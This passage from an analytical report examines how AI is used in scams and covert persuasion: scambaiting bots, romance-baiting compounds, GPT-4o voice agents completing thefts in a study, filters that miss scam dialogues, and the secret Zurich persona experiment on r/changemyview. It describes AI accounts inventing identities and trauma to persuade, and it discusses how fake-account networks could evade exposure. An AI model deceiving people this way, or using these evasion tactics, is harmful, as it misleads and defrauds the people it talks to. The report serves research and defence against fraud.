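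Scammers have more to lose when they share payment details. If a scammer must reveal a bank account that would cost $1,000 to replace, and a real target is by then worth $1,000, the scammer should go ahead only if the target is more likely real than fake. Disclosing an account is therefore better evidence than a long conversation that the scammer believes the target is real. More than a third of the scammers who answered the emails disclosed one. Payment details were much rarer in CHATTERBOX, where cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9% of conversations and Cash App accounts in 3.7%, typically after 70 messages or more. Most conversations had ended by then.

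Even a scammer who discloses an account may not believe the victim is real, because there is almost no risk in disclosing an account that is easy to replace. Pitumpe and Rahmati asked one scammer for a cryptocurrency address several times and received a different one each time. The scammer explained that each address was valid for 30 minutes.

Scammers may also miss clues because they work carelessly. Anansi found most of the scammers' phone numbers on public sites where people report scams, then replied to messages the scammers had sent to somebody else. A scammer who kept a list of recipients could have checked it and seen that the replying number was missing. Those who answered generally treated the reply as a new lead, apparently because they send messages in bulk and don't track who receives them. They were therefore already unlikely to notice anything wrong when the language model began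 writing.

*Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) studied Lenny, an older system made up of 16 recordings of an apparently elderly man. A script played the recordings in a fixed order whenever the caller paused, returning to the fifth after the sixteenth. Lenny had no speech recognition or AI, yet callers clearly recognised it as a bot in only 5% of the calls studied.

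That figure comes from recordings that Lenny's operator chose to publish, which averaged just under ten minutes. In a fuller log of 19,402 calls, 78% lasted less than two minutes, partly because of call-forwarding faults. The callers included telemarketers as well as fraudsters. Even so, if a loop of recordings can occupy a caller for ten minutes, much of an AI persona's success may be due to the scammer rather than the AI. CHATTERBOX is still stronger evidence about long conversations, because a loop could not answer questions about a selfie or remember a bedtime for a month.

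### Newer systems and wary scammers

Accounts of later systems give similar conversation lengths but no detection rates. At a conference in August 2026, Mirian described more than 1,000 conversations that lasted seven or eight days on average, with a review every ten steps. Spokoyny and Vogler co-founded her company, BeeSafe AI, so this average does not independently confirm CHATTERBOX's 7.8 days.

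Voice systems have kept scammers engaged for much less time. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, from Australia's Economic Accelerator, reports that the longest call handled by Apate.ai's bots lasted 54 minutes. The company says its bots occupy scammers for 600 hours a month and that one telephone company uses the technology to block almost 10,000 scam calls a day. If the bots answered all of those calls, the average call would last about seven seconds.

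Another weakness of scambaiting systems is repetition across conversations. Siadati and colleagues found that their personas reused the same phrases in many emails, especially when asking where to send money, and warned that this might help scammers detect them. One scammer would probably see nothing odd in a polite request for bank details, but a gang that compared its inboxes might see the same request from several supposed victims.

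Scammers will have more reason to exchange information as fake victims become common. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, scamming stops being profitable once the share of fake victims passes certain thresholds. When both sides improve at the same pace, the defenders gain more, though this result depends on the model's assumptions about costs and skill.

How much a mistake matters also depends on the share of fakes. To someone who thinks fakes are very rare, a mistake is weak evidence of one, which may be why participants in the seven-day experiment excused the mistakes they noticed. But if one target in ten is fake, and AI systems say good morning in the evening 20 times as often as people do, a target who makes that mistake has a 69% chance of being fake. With the costs in the earlier example, the scammer would keep chatting but no longer reveal the bank account.

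## Which stages of real scams are given to AI

Who a scam gang trusts with each stage of the work suggests where it expects mistakes to do serious harm. A gang can leave a stage to untrained workers or a chatbot if it can tolerate losing the targets they put off. It will keep its best people for a stage where one bad message can waste weeks of work.

The most detailed evidence comes from Gressel and colleagues, who ran the seven-day experiment and also interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of making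 recordings. Former captives are probably reliable about their own daily work, but less so about their managers' plans.

### How compounds divide the work

Workers first contact strangers in bulk and drop those who seem poor, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. They spend weeks or months building trust with the rest. In the money stage, someone persuades the target to invest on a fake platform, then invents fees when the target tries to withdraw.

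In one Myanmar scam division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13%, about 40 people, took the money, laundered it, supervised everyone else and ran the technology. Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% to scam labour in general in their abstract, but the staffing data come from this one division.

Low-level workers followed scripts and had to hand targets over after winning their trust. The paper reports in one place that all 145 insiders described senior specialists handling the money stage, and in another that 127 reported hand-offs. Either way, the practice seems standard. Gangs reserve the short money stage for their most skilled people because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

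This rule also keeps junior human workers away from the money, so it isn't specific to AI. It is evidence that late mistakes are damaging whoever makes them. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep running the money stage even after gangs automate the rest, because it requires improvising and reading the target's mood closely.

The gangs also try to make mistakes harder to notice. One worker posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men wouldn't ask about the details. If a target wants a video call, the gang may arrange a brief one with face-swapping software or a stand-in.

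When a target becomes suspicious, workers try to regain their trust. One victim refused to invest for a long time and told the scammer that it was risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. The victim eventually gave in. So a gang that drops doubters in the first few days will work patiently on the doubts of someone it has already spent weeks on.

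### What a late mistake costs

A calculation shows why a gang might automate some stages and not others. Suppose it spends $10,000 on first contact, $50,000 on trust-building and $5,000 on the money stage to get a given number of victims. It could replace the workers at one stage with a free AI system that loses some targets the workers would have kept. To get the same number of victims, the gang would then have to start with more strangers and pay for more work at every earlier stage.

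| Stage given to AI | Labour saved | Share of targets AI can lose before the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | $10,000 | nearly all |
| Trust-building | $50,000 | 83% |
| Money stage | $5,000 | 8% |

If AI loses 8% of the targets at the money stage, finding and befriending replacements costs about $5,000, which cancels the saving. During trust-building, AI could ruin four conversations out of five and still be worth using. The dollar figures are invented, but the money stage will usually be the worst one to give to AI, even if AI makes no more errors there than elsewhere, because it has the least labour to save and losing a target then wastes the most earlier work. The calculation assumes that there are always more strangers to contact and that nobody who leaves reports the gang.

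None of the insiders described an AI system running the whole trust-building stage, although these figures suggest gangs would have automated it first. Their main explanation was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. If replacing its workers saves no money, a gang has no reason to do it, however few mistakes the AI makes.

The price of a language model is unlikely to be the only obstacle, though. The language model for CHATTERBOX, the system that posed as scam victims, cost only about $2 a day at peak use. The insiders may have had more expensive models in mind, or may have counted the engineers and reviewers such a system needs. Either way, the continued use of human workers is weak evidence of whether gangs think AI would make too many mistakes.

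### Where the gangs use AI

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI in more detail. All 34 people they interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers routinely used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from a pasted chat history. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as generating many versions of an opening message or helping one worker chat with several targets at once. The 34 were not a random sample, so some compounds may still operate without AI.

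In this arrangement, AI probably removes more signs of a scam than it adds. A worker who writes poor Spanish can send fluent Spanish, and can check each draft for mistakes such as a wrong name before sending it. The pasted history also gives the model the details it must keep consistent about the persona. But a worker handling five conversations at once has less time to check each draft, so the risk of sending an error grows as the gang tries to save more labour.

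### Two scams that used ChatGPT

OpenAI can see some of this work because scammers paste their conversations into its products. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, whose operators mainly used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they asked it to reply as a flirtatious young woman and supplied her name, education, job and hobbies. The operators made excuses when targets asked for photographs.

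The operators often approached men over 40, many of them in medical professions, by replying to their social media posts about golf. Some of those posts were months or years old, so the replies might have seemed odd. Many of the operators' own posts got no response. Several conversations ended when the target called the exchange a scam or told the scammer to go away.

These errors ended real scam conversations, but OpenAI doesn't report how many ended this way or what gave the scam away. The targets may have noticed a contradiction or an artificial phrase, or recognized the familiar story about a relative with investment tips. Other conversations mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI infers from this that some targets lost money, though it couldn't see whether anyone paid.

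A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a more automated operation, "Date Bait", which also very likely came from Cambodia. It advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men, and the advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist. The chatbot asked what sort of woman and relationship the man wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT took over, with some further automation. A "mentor" later pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment than the last.

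The chatbot's role as a receptionist was easy because people who click on an advertisement expect stock replies from a receptionist and don't expect to learn much about her life. Its part of the conversation was probably short, and if a man left, the gang lost little more than the price of the click. A chatbot playing an engineer who has to be someone's closest friend for three months would have far more chances to make a mistake.

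AI also helped in the later stages, but it did less on its own. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages that pressured targets, and managers used it to analyse accounts and produce daily reports on how much each target might still pay. The chatbot had answered men directly at the start, but a person was in charge when the gang asked for money.

Targets can also check the figures scammers give them at the money stage. In one letter, a scammer demanded Rp 20.5 million to correct an invented data error and promised a "35% bonus" of Rp 39.86 million, almost twice the payment. The bonus is miscalculated unless the 35% refers to a larger balance. OpenAI converts the payment to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

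OpenAI says Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures, which come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Workers with quotas have reason to exaggerate to their supervisors. The two cases can show how scammers divided the work between people and AI, but not whether the more automated scam succeeded more often.

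### Talking and carrying out

A scam can require both persuading the victim and carrying out the theft. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested only whether AI could carry out the theft in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*. They gave GPT-4o a voice and a web browser, and a researcher played a credulous victim who would hand over a password. The agent then had to log in and complete the theft on a real website. The researchers tried each scam five times and counted the actions in successful attempts.

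The last column shows the reliability per action, calculated as the overall success rate raised to the power of one over the number of actions. This assumes that every action is equally reliable and that a single failure makes the whole attempt fail.

| Scam | Actions | Success rate | Implied reliability per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram login theft | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Gmail login theft | 5 | 60% | 90% |
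| Gift card theft by a fake tax official | 13 | 20% | 88% |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 16 | 40% | 94% |
| Bank transfer | 26 | 20% | 94% |

Task length alone doesn't explain these results. The agent did no better on a task with four actions than on one with 16, and its implied success rate per action was higher on the bank transfer than on the Gmail theft. If each action had succeeded 90% of the time, the agent would have completed a 26-action task about 7% of the time, instead of the observed 20%. Many failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password, which can make a short task fail as easily as a long one.

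With only five attempts per scam, however, a success rate of 20% means one success. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would succeed at least once in five attempts about 30% of the time. The figures are therefore also compatible with a constant reliability of 90% on the Gmail and bank tasks.

In the log of the successful bank transfer, at least five of the agent's 26 actions went wrong. It failed once to find the recipient, twice to enter the amount, once to move to the next page and once to enter the date. It retried each step and finished in about three minutes. If each such failure had ended the attempt, an agent that failed this often would have completed the task less than 1% of the time. The percentages in the table therefore reflect only the errors that ruined an attempt, not those the agent recovered from.

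An agent can recover from errors when carrying out a theft too, at least where it can try again. It can fill in a web form repeatedly with little effort, but a person who has heard two different names may remember both. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current agents probably have much less trouble with a bank's website. In romance-baiting, the victim opens the account and sends the money, so the AI doesn't have to operate the website.

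*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) studied scams in which a caller tries to trick someone into giving up money or information. In the study, 4,100 US adults received a recording or transcript of a scam call and said how they would respond. The recordings used six AI voice models or human speakers. Across five types of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36%, for a call from a supposed relative in distress.

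These figures don't show how many people would fall victim to a real scam, because some participants were merely unsure, nobody's money was at risk, and people may react differently when their own phone rings. The AI also never had to answer an awkward question, so mistakes had no chance to accumulate. Multiplying the 16.5% by the 36% average success rate in Fang and colleagues' experiment gives about 6%. This only roughly illustrates how the two skills combine, because the studies used different scams and neither tested a complete one.

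Heiding and colleagues found that compliance depended most on how persuasive the caller seemed, regardless of whether participants thought the caller was human. Participants recognised AI voices as AI 70% of the time, but also mistook more than half of the human voices for AI. They were suspicious of callers in general and could hardly tell AI and human voices apart. Signs that a caller is AI may also matter less in a brief call about a bank card than in a romance scam, where the relationship depends on the other person being real.

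Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI calls could be profitable with several of the models, while human callers on US wages would lose money. Compounds that force people to work don't pay US wages, so this comparison is more useful for predicting who might enter the business than when existing gangs will automate.

Criminals can already buy software that automates the whole call. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Group-IB found a kit called Balonx, in which a language model speaks to victims as a bank employee named Carolina. KnowBe4 sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously. The kit uses GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that lost track in the tests by Laban's team. That weakness probably matters less here, because a call lasts minutes and the Carolina persona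 needs little backstory. The kit's existence doesn't show how many people it deceives.

### Filters that read one message at a time

AI companies offer filters that check text for harmful content. To test them, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. They used generated dialogues because they considered it unethical to send real victims' conversations to outside companies. Three specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers ran each message through three filters and counted a dialogue as flagged if any of its messages was flagged.

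| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that every flag was a false positive. In one dialogue, OpenAI's filter had classified a playful remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore report a detection rate of zero.

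The filters failed because the individual messages were harmless. A tax scam contains threats and demands within a few lines, but a question about someone's day looks the same whether it comes from a friend or a scammer. The dialogues also stopped before the scammer would ask for money, which would have been more suspicious. The OpenAI and Google filters mainly detect abusive language and missed the tax scams as well, so only Llama Guard's results allow a meaningful comparison between kinds of fraud.

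The mistaken alarms may still help distinguish scams from ordinary chats. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues but only one of the 250 ordinary chats. The difference could be explained by the ordinary chats being shorter or less flirtatious, if they were. A fairer test would compare the scams with genuine courtships of the same length.

### Whole conversations and payments

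Gressel and colleagues recommend, but haven't tested, a system that reads an entire conversation and looks for a suspicious sequence, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) presents a related system for messaging apps. It uses a language model to predict a scammer's replies and explains the danger to the user as the conversation proceeds.

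Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms if it read everyone's messages. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a romance-baiting scam, and a detector catches 90% of the scams while wrongly flagging 0.4% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would find 90 scams and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only 2% of its warnings would be right. A bank could use the same detector only where fraud is much more likely, such as on first-time transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. If one in 50 of those transfers were fraudulent, 82% of the warnings would be right.

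A bank sees the payment but not the friendship that led to it. A dating app may see only the opening messages, because scammers soon move their targets to encrypted apps. An AI company sees whatever scam workers paste into its model, which is how OpenAI could reconstruct the two Cambodian operations. It would see nothing from a gang that ran a downloadable model on its own computers.

The best evidence that outsiders can interrupt a long scam comes from the FBI's Operation Level Up, in which agents use complaint data to identify victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and warn them. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), agents notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 per person. One man was about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement account.

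The 78% excludes people who recognised a scam early and never became victims, so it doesn't mean that only 22% of all targets ever notice. But it shows that many people who have already sent money remain deceived until someone outside the relationship contacts them. Most of these victims had missed or excused any slips the scammers had made by then.

Banks can also stop money after a victim has sent it. In 2025 the FBI and its banking partners froze 58% of the money that criminals tried to steal in 3,900 cases ($679 million of $1.16 billion). Few of these cases seem to have been romance-baiting. Most past cases involved fake business emails, and the recent growth came from technical-support scams and hijacked accounts. Among victims aged 60 or over, investment fraud made up 64 of 642 cases. A company may discover within days that it has paid a false invoice, while the victim of a fake investment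 may see growing apparent profits for months and have no reason to call the bank.

Freezing a scammer's bank account can protect later targets. In March 2025, the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a house buyer in Missouri. When an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account in April, the bank recognised the account and questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money. This was email fraud, but a romance-baiting gang that reuses an account runs the same risk, however convincing its personas are.

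### Reported losses

Americans reported far larger losses per complaint from investment scams, many of which last for weeks, than from scams that usually take minutes. The table uses the FBI's figures for 2025, and its last column gives the share of losses that came from complaints mentioning AI.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint | Linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
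| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 | 4.8% |

Fake cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.2 billion of the investment losses, up 25% from 2024. The FBI classifies romance-baiting mostly by how the money was lost, so it probably counts many of the victims under investment fraud. Total reported losses from internet crime were $20.9 billion.

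The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, collects its own scam reports. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributes $7.9 billion of that total to investment scams, close to the FBI's figure. The two agencies' totals can't be added together, because some people report to both. The FTC (2026) also received more than a million reports of imposter scams, in which criminals pose as, for example, a toll agency. Reported losses from these scams were $3.5 billion, an average of less than $3,500 per report.

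Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the FBI's total. Only 626 of the 23,159 complaints about romance and confidence scams (2.7%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $19 million. That category includes calls that imitate a relative's voice. Yet all 34 scam insiders interviewed since late 2024 said they used AI every day.

The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. Translation and polishing leave few visible traces, and some of the scams may not have used AI at all. People who complain have usually learned that their friend was a fraud, but nobody has told them that AI may have written some of the messages. Participants in the seven-day experiment were given that hint. Without it, victims who look back at oddities in the conversation can attribute them to the scammer.

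## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

For four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with users of r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit. The users thought they were debating other people. They found out in April 2025 only because the researchers came forward, whereas most fraud victims never learn whether AI wrote the messages that deceived them.

The forum has about 3.8 million subscribers. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the user's view, even partly, the user awards it a "delta". The forum therefore keeps a public record of who persuaded whom.

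### How the experiment worked

The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their methods in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, their software selected new posts that a language model could answer without information about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the model received only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the user's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, replies in the forum's usual style came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

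The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winner for harmful content and posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. Nobody on the forum saw the other 15 drafts, so mistakes in them did no harm.

The researchers set up 34 accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) reports that they posted 1,783 comments. The forum's moderators later released a smaller archive, in which Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) counted 1,532 comments from 33 accounts across 1,515 discussions. The AI accounts therefore rarely wrote twice in the same discussion, unless the missing comments were mostly follow-up replies. A typical attempt at persuasion was a single comment of about 226 words.

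### How many minds changed

| Source of comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The difference between the personalised and generic comments is small enough to be due to chance, and personal information also added little in the British experiments on political persuasion. The difference between AI and people is much larger, but that comparison has several weaknesses.

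The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded the 583 that users later deleted. Users may be more likely to delete a post if the replies annoyed them, in which case discarding those posts would make the AI look better than it was. A cruder calculation that avoids this problem is to divide all 137 deltas the researchers reported by all 1,783 comments, which gives 7.7%. That is about half the average rate in the table but still nearly three times the human rate, even though the 1,783 comments include some that Reddit had hidden from everyone.

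The human rate also covers every top-level comment, including hasty ones, whereas the AI system submitted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic and personalised conditions did better than about 99% of them, and better than 96% to 98% of those who had earned at least 30 deltas.

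Another problem is that the AI could lie about itself. In his blog post *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison discusses the AI's instructions, which prohibited deception about facts and real events but let it make up a persona and past experiences. He points out that the results may only show that debaters who can invent personal stories beat debaters who stick to the truth. A fourth condition without invented stories would have tested this. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that some of the supposedly human commenters may also have used AI.

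The controlled experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are therefore better evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people. A delta also records only what someone said at the time, on a forum where people ask to have their minds changed. Hidden persuasion may be much less effective on people who haven't asked for it. Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a chatbot that slipped in arguments over eight weeks moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

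### A new identity for each argument

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and found that the AI claimed an identity, a job or an experience of its own in 43% of them. The accounts posed as a trauma counsellor, a survivor of statutory rape and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, among others. One account, genevievestrome, wrote "as a Black man".

The system seems to have had no way to keep these claims consistent. According to the draft, the model received only the post's title and text in the generic condition, plus facts about the other person in the personalised condition. The draft mentions no step that gave the model the account's earlier comments. An account could therefore claim to have a wife in one discussion and to be single in the next, even if nothing was lost from the model's context. This differs from persona drift because the account had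 no fixed persona.

Jaidka and Ahmed labelled each comment separately and didn't compare comments by the same account, so it remains unclear whether any account contradicted itself from one discussion to another. Anyone with the archive could check by sorting the comments by account.

One comment, however, appears to contradict itself. In an argument about immigration, the account markusruscht wrote that his wife's parents had both immigrated from El Salvador, but a few lines later wrote that her mother was born in the United States, just inside the border. The account also wrote that everyone in the family who immigrated had done so legally, then made an exception for her father, who got amnesty in 1993. The comment had won its tournament and passed a researcher's check, although that check was for harm.

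A generous reader could reconcile the two statements about the mother by assuming she was born in the United States and raised in El Salvador. Willison quotes the passage because the family is invented and doesn't mention the contradiction, which suggests that even someone who knows a story is false can miss an inconsistency in it.

### What readers missed and filters caught

The researchers write that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence that nobody noticed than it would be on other forums, because r/changemyview forbids users to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. Someone who suspected a bot had reason to report it privately or move on. But the moderators didn't know about the experiment either, so if any readers recognised the AI, their suspicions didn't expose the experiment.

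Reddit's automated spam filters did much better. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that they shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, so those accounts could still post but nobody else could see their posts. The researchers said the remaining 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be their combined output, since 13 accounts each posting ten times a day would have produced more than 15,000 comments in four months. Each account therefore wrote about one comment a day, which may have helped it avoid the filters.

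The accounts' risk of being removed by the filters clearly fell over time. If only 38% had kept surviving each fortnight, as they did initially, an account would have had about a one in 4,000 chance of lasting four months, but 13 apparently lasted that long. This may be only because the filters removed the accounts that were easiest to catch first, much as suspicious targets leave a scam early.

A filter can also remove an account without exposing it as AI-run. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson says the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, which fits the figure of 21 out of 34. But Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Spam filters can react to how an account behaves as well as to what it writes, so the bans don't show that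 the software detected AI text or inconsistent life stories. The bans also didn't lead anyone to the other 13 accounts.

### How the experiment became public

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, not from any sign that the accounts were AI. The researchers contacted them on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and offered to inform the forum. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators announced the experiment themselves on 26 April.

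Tom Bartlett, who wrote the Atlantic article, told NPR (2025) that he didn't think anyone would have known if the researchers had kept quiet. He had read dozens of the comments knowing they came from AI, and most still seemed reasonable and genuine to him. Most participants in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues could pick out the AI once they knew about it. But they had a week of messages and a human partner for comparison, while a forum reader usually has one comment.

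The moderators objected mainly that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent in a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and they were especially angry about the false claims of trauma. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for guessing users' personal details falsely told the model that those users had consented. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

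The researchers replied that people who knew about the experiment would not have behaved naturally, that the question was important to society, and that they had reviewed every comment. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning, according to the moderators' announcement, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands. The researchers then apologised, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data.

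The later analysis by Jaidka and Ahmed suggests that the comments showed signs of AI authorship, but only when many were examined together. Three quarters of them cited an outside source such as a law or a study, and nearly all claimed some kind of authority. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments made no such claim. The AI comments also disagreed with the other person more often, though this may partly reflect the forum's rule that every top-level comment must challenge the original post. Jaidka and Ahmed have not yet compared AI and human comments from the same discussions. A single comment that cites a study looks normal, so this pattern could help a platform or a researcher more than someone reading one reply.

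### A short comment and a long history

Thousands of people on a forum each see a small part of what a persona says, whereas a person in a private chat sees everything it has said to them. A user who argued with markusruscht about immigration had no reason to know what the account had claimed about itself in a discussion of schools. Each comment was a short attempt at persuasion that could win a delta even if it contained errors.

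But Reddit also gave each account a public profile page that listed its past comments in order. Anyone who opened it would read dozens of separate attempts at persuasion as one person's history, and claims that caused no problem in their own discussions could contradict each other.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the risk of contradiction grows as an account posts more comments. It assumes that 43% of an account's comments each contain one claim about its identity, and that any two of these claims have a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs. The 1% is invented, and the independence is a simplification. The second row uses the average number of archived comments per account, and the third uses what that average would be if the 13 surviving accounts had written the whole archive.

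| Comments in the history | Claims about identity | Pairs that could conflict | Chance of at least one conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 46 | 20 | 190 | 85% |
| 118 | 51 | 1,275 | over 99.9% |

The risk of being exposed by a reader who checks the profile therefore rises as the account ages, although the risk from spam filters fell. Such a reader can find a contradiction, conclude that the account is fake and report it without ever writing to it. The persona then gets no chance to apologise, whereas the AI that forgot a participant's name in the seven-day experiment did.

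Readers seldom check an account's past comments. Reading fifty of them takes far longer than reading one reply, and most readers will never meet the account again. They also lose almost nothing by reaching a wrong conclusion about housing policy. They can often judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but when a comment relies on the writer's experience, whether they should trust it depends on whether the writer really had that experience.

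Even if readers very rarely check an account's history, though, someone is likely to do so eventually. If 200 people read each comment and one reader in 10,000 studies the account's history, an account with 118 comments has about a 90% chance of being checked at least once. No reader is known to have exposed any of the 13 accounts in four months. Either checks were rarer than this, or the histories were more consistent than the method suggests, or readers who noticed a contradiction excused it or kept it to themselves. Since mid-2025, Reddit has let users hide their comments from their profiles, which makes such checks harder for ordinary readers.

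An operator could reduce the risk by showing the model its account's earlier comments before it writes a new one. The operator could also replace the accounts every few weeks to keep their histories short, but new accounts have to get past the spam filters. At the rate in this experiment, the operator would have to open 34 accounts to keep 13.

Exposure also does more damage on a forum than in a private chat. A romance scammer whose target discovers a contradiction loses that one target, but a forum reader who discovers one can warn everybody else about everything the account has written, including comments that won deltas months before. If several accounts share habits or technical traces, exposing one may also lead investigators to the rest.

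## Networks of fake commenters and the spread of exposure

A scammer with 100 personas runs 100 separate conversations, and each target normally sees only one of them. The fake accounts in an influence operation have to act together to make one view look popular. They repeat the same claims and publicly repost and reply to each other, which gives an investigator ways to get from one account to the next.

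Suppose each of the 100 accounts has a 1% chance of exposure per month. The operator then has a 63% chance of losing at least one account in a given month (1 − 0.99^100). If the accounts have nothing traceable in common, the operator loses about one a month on average and still has about 89 after a year. If exposing any one account reveals all the others, the chance that the network lasts a year is about six in a million.

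Linked exposure occurs when exposing one account or persona leads to the discovery of others. This can happen because accounts share wording, posting times, images, creation dates or a web server.

Most networks fall between the two extremes. Suppose any two accounts have a 0.5% chance of sharing a detail that investigators can trace, and investigators follow every such link they find. The table shows what the operator would then lose if one account were exposed.

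| Accounts in the network | Average links per account | Accounts lost after one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| 400 | 2 | about 320 in four cases out of five, otherwise a few |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 990 in nearly every case |

Exposure soon stops spreading if each exposed account leads to fewer than one new account on average, and it reaches most of the network if each leads to several. A network can therefore become fragile just by growing, even if its operator is as careful as before. Real links are less random than this calculation implies, since a single shared server can connect every account.

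### The Breakout Scale

An operator loses little when a network is taken down if nobody was reading it. Investigators usually use the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation spread. Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, set out the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020).

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
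| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeated its content |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeated it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence |

The scale uses only what outsiders can observe, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Investigators also apply it loosely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because its videos appeared on several platforms. But Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them, which seems closer to Category 2.

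View counts can also be misleading. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Turkish company sold access to about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. Its software let users set how many artificial views a target would get, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2.

### Three Chinese comment networks

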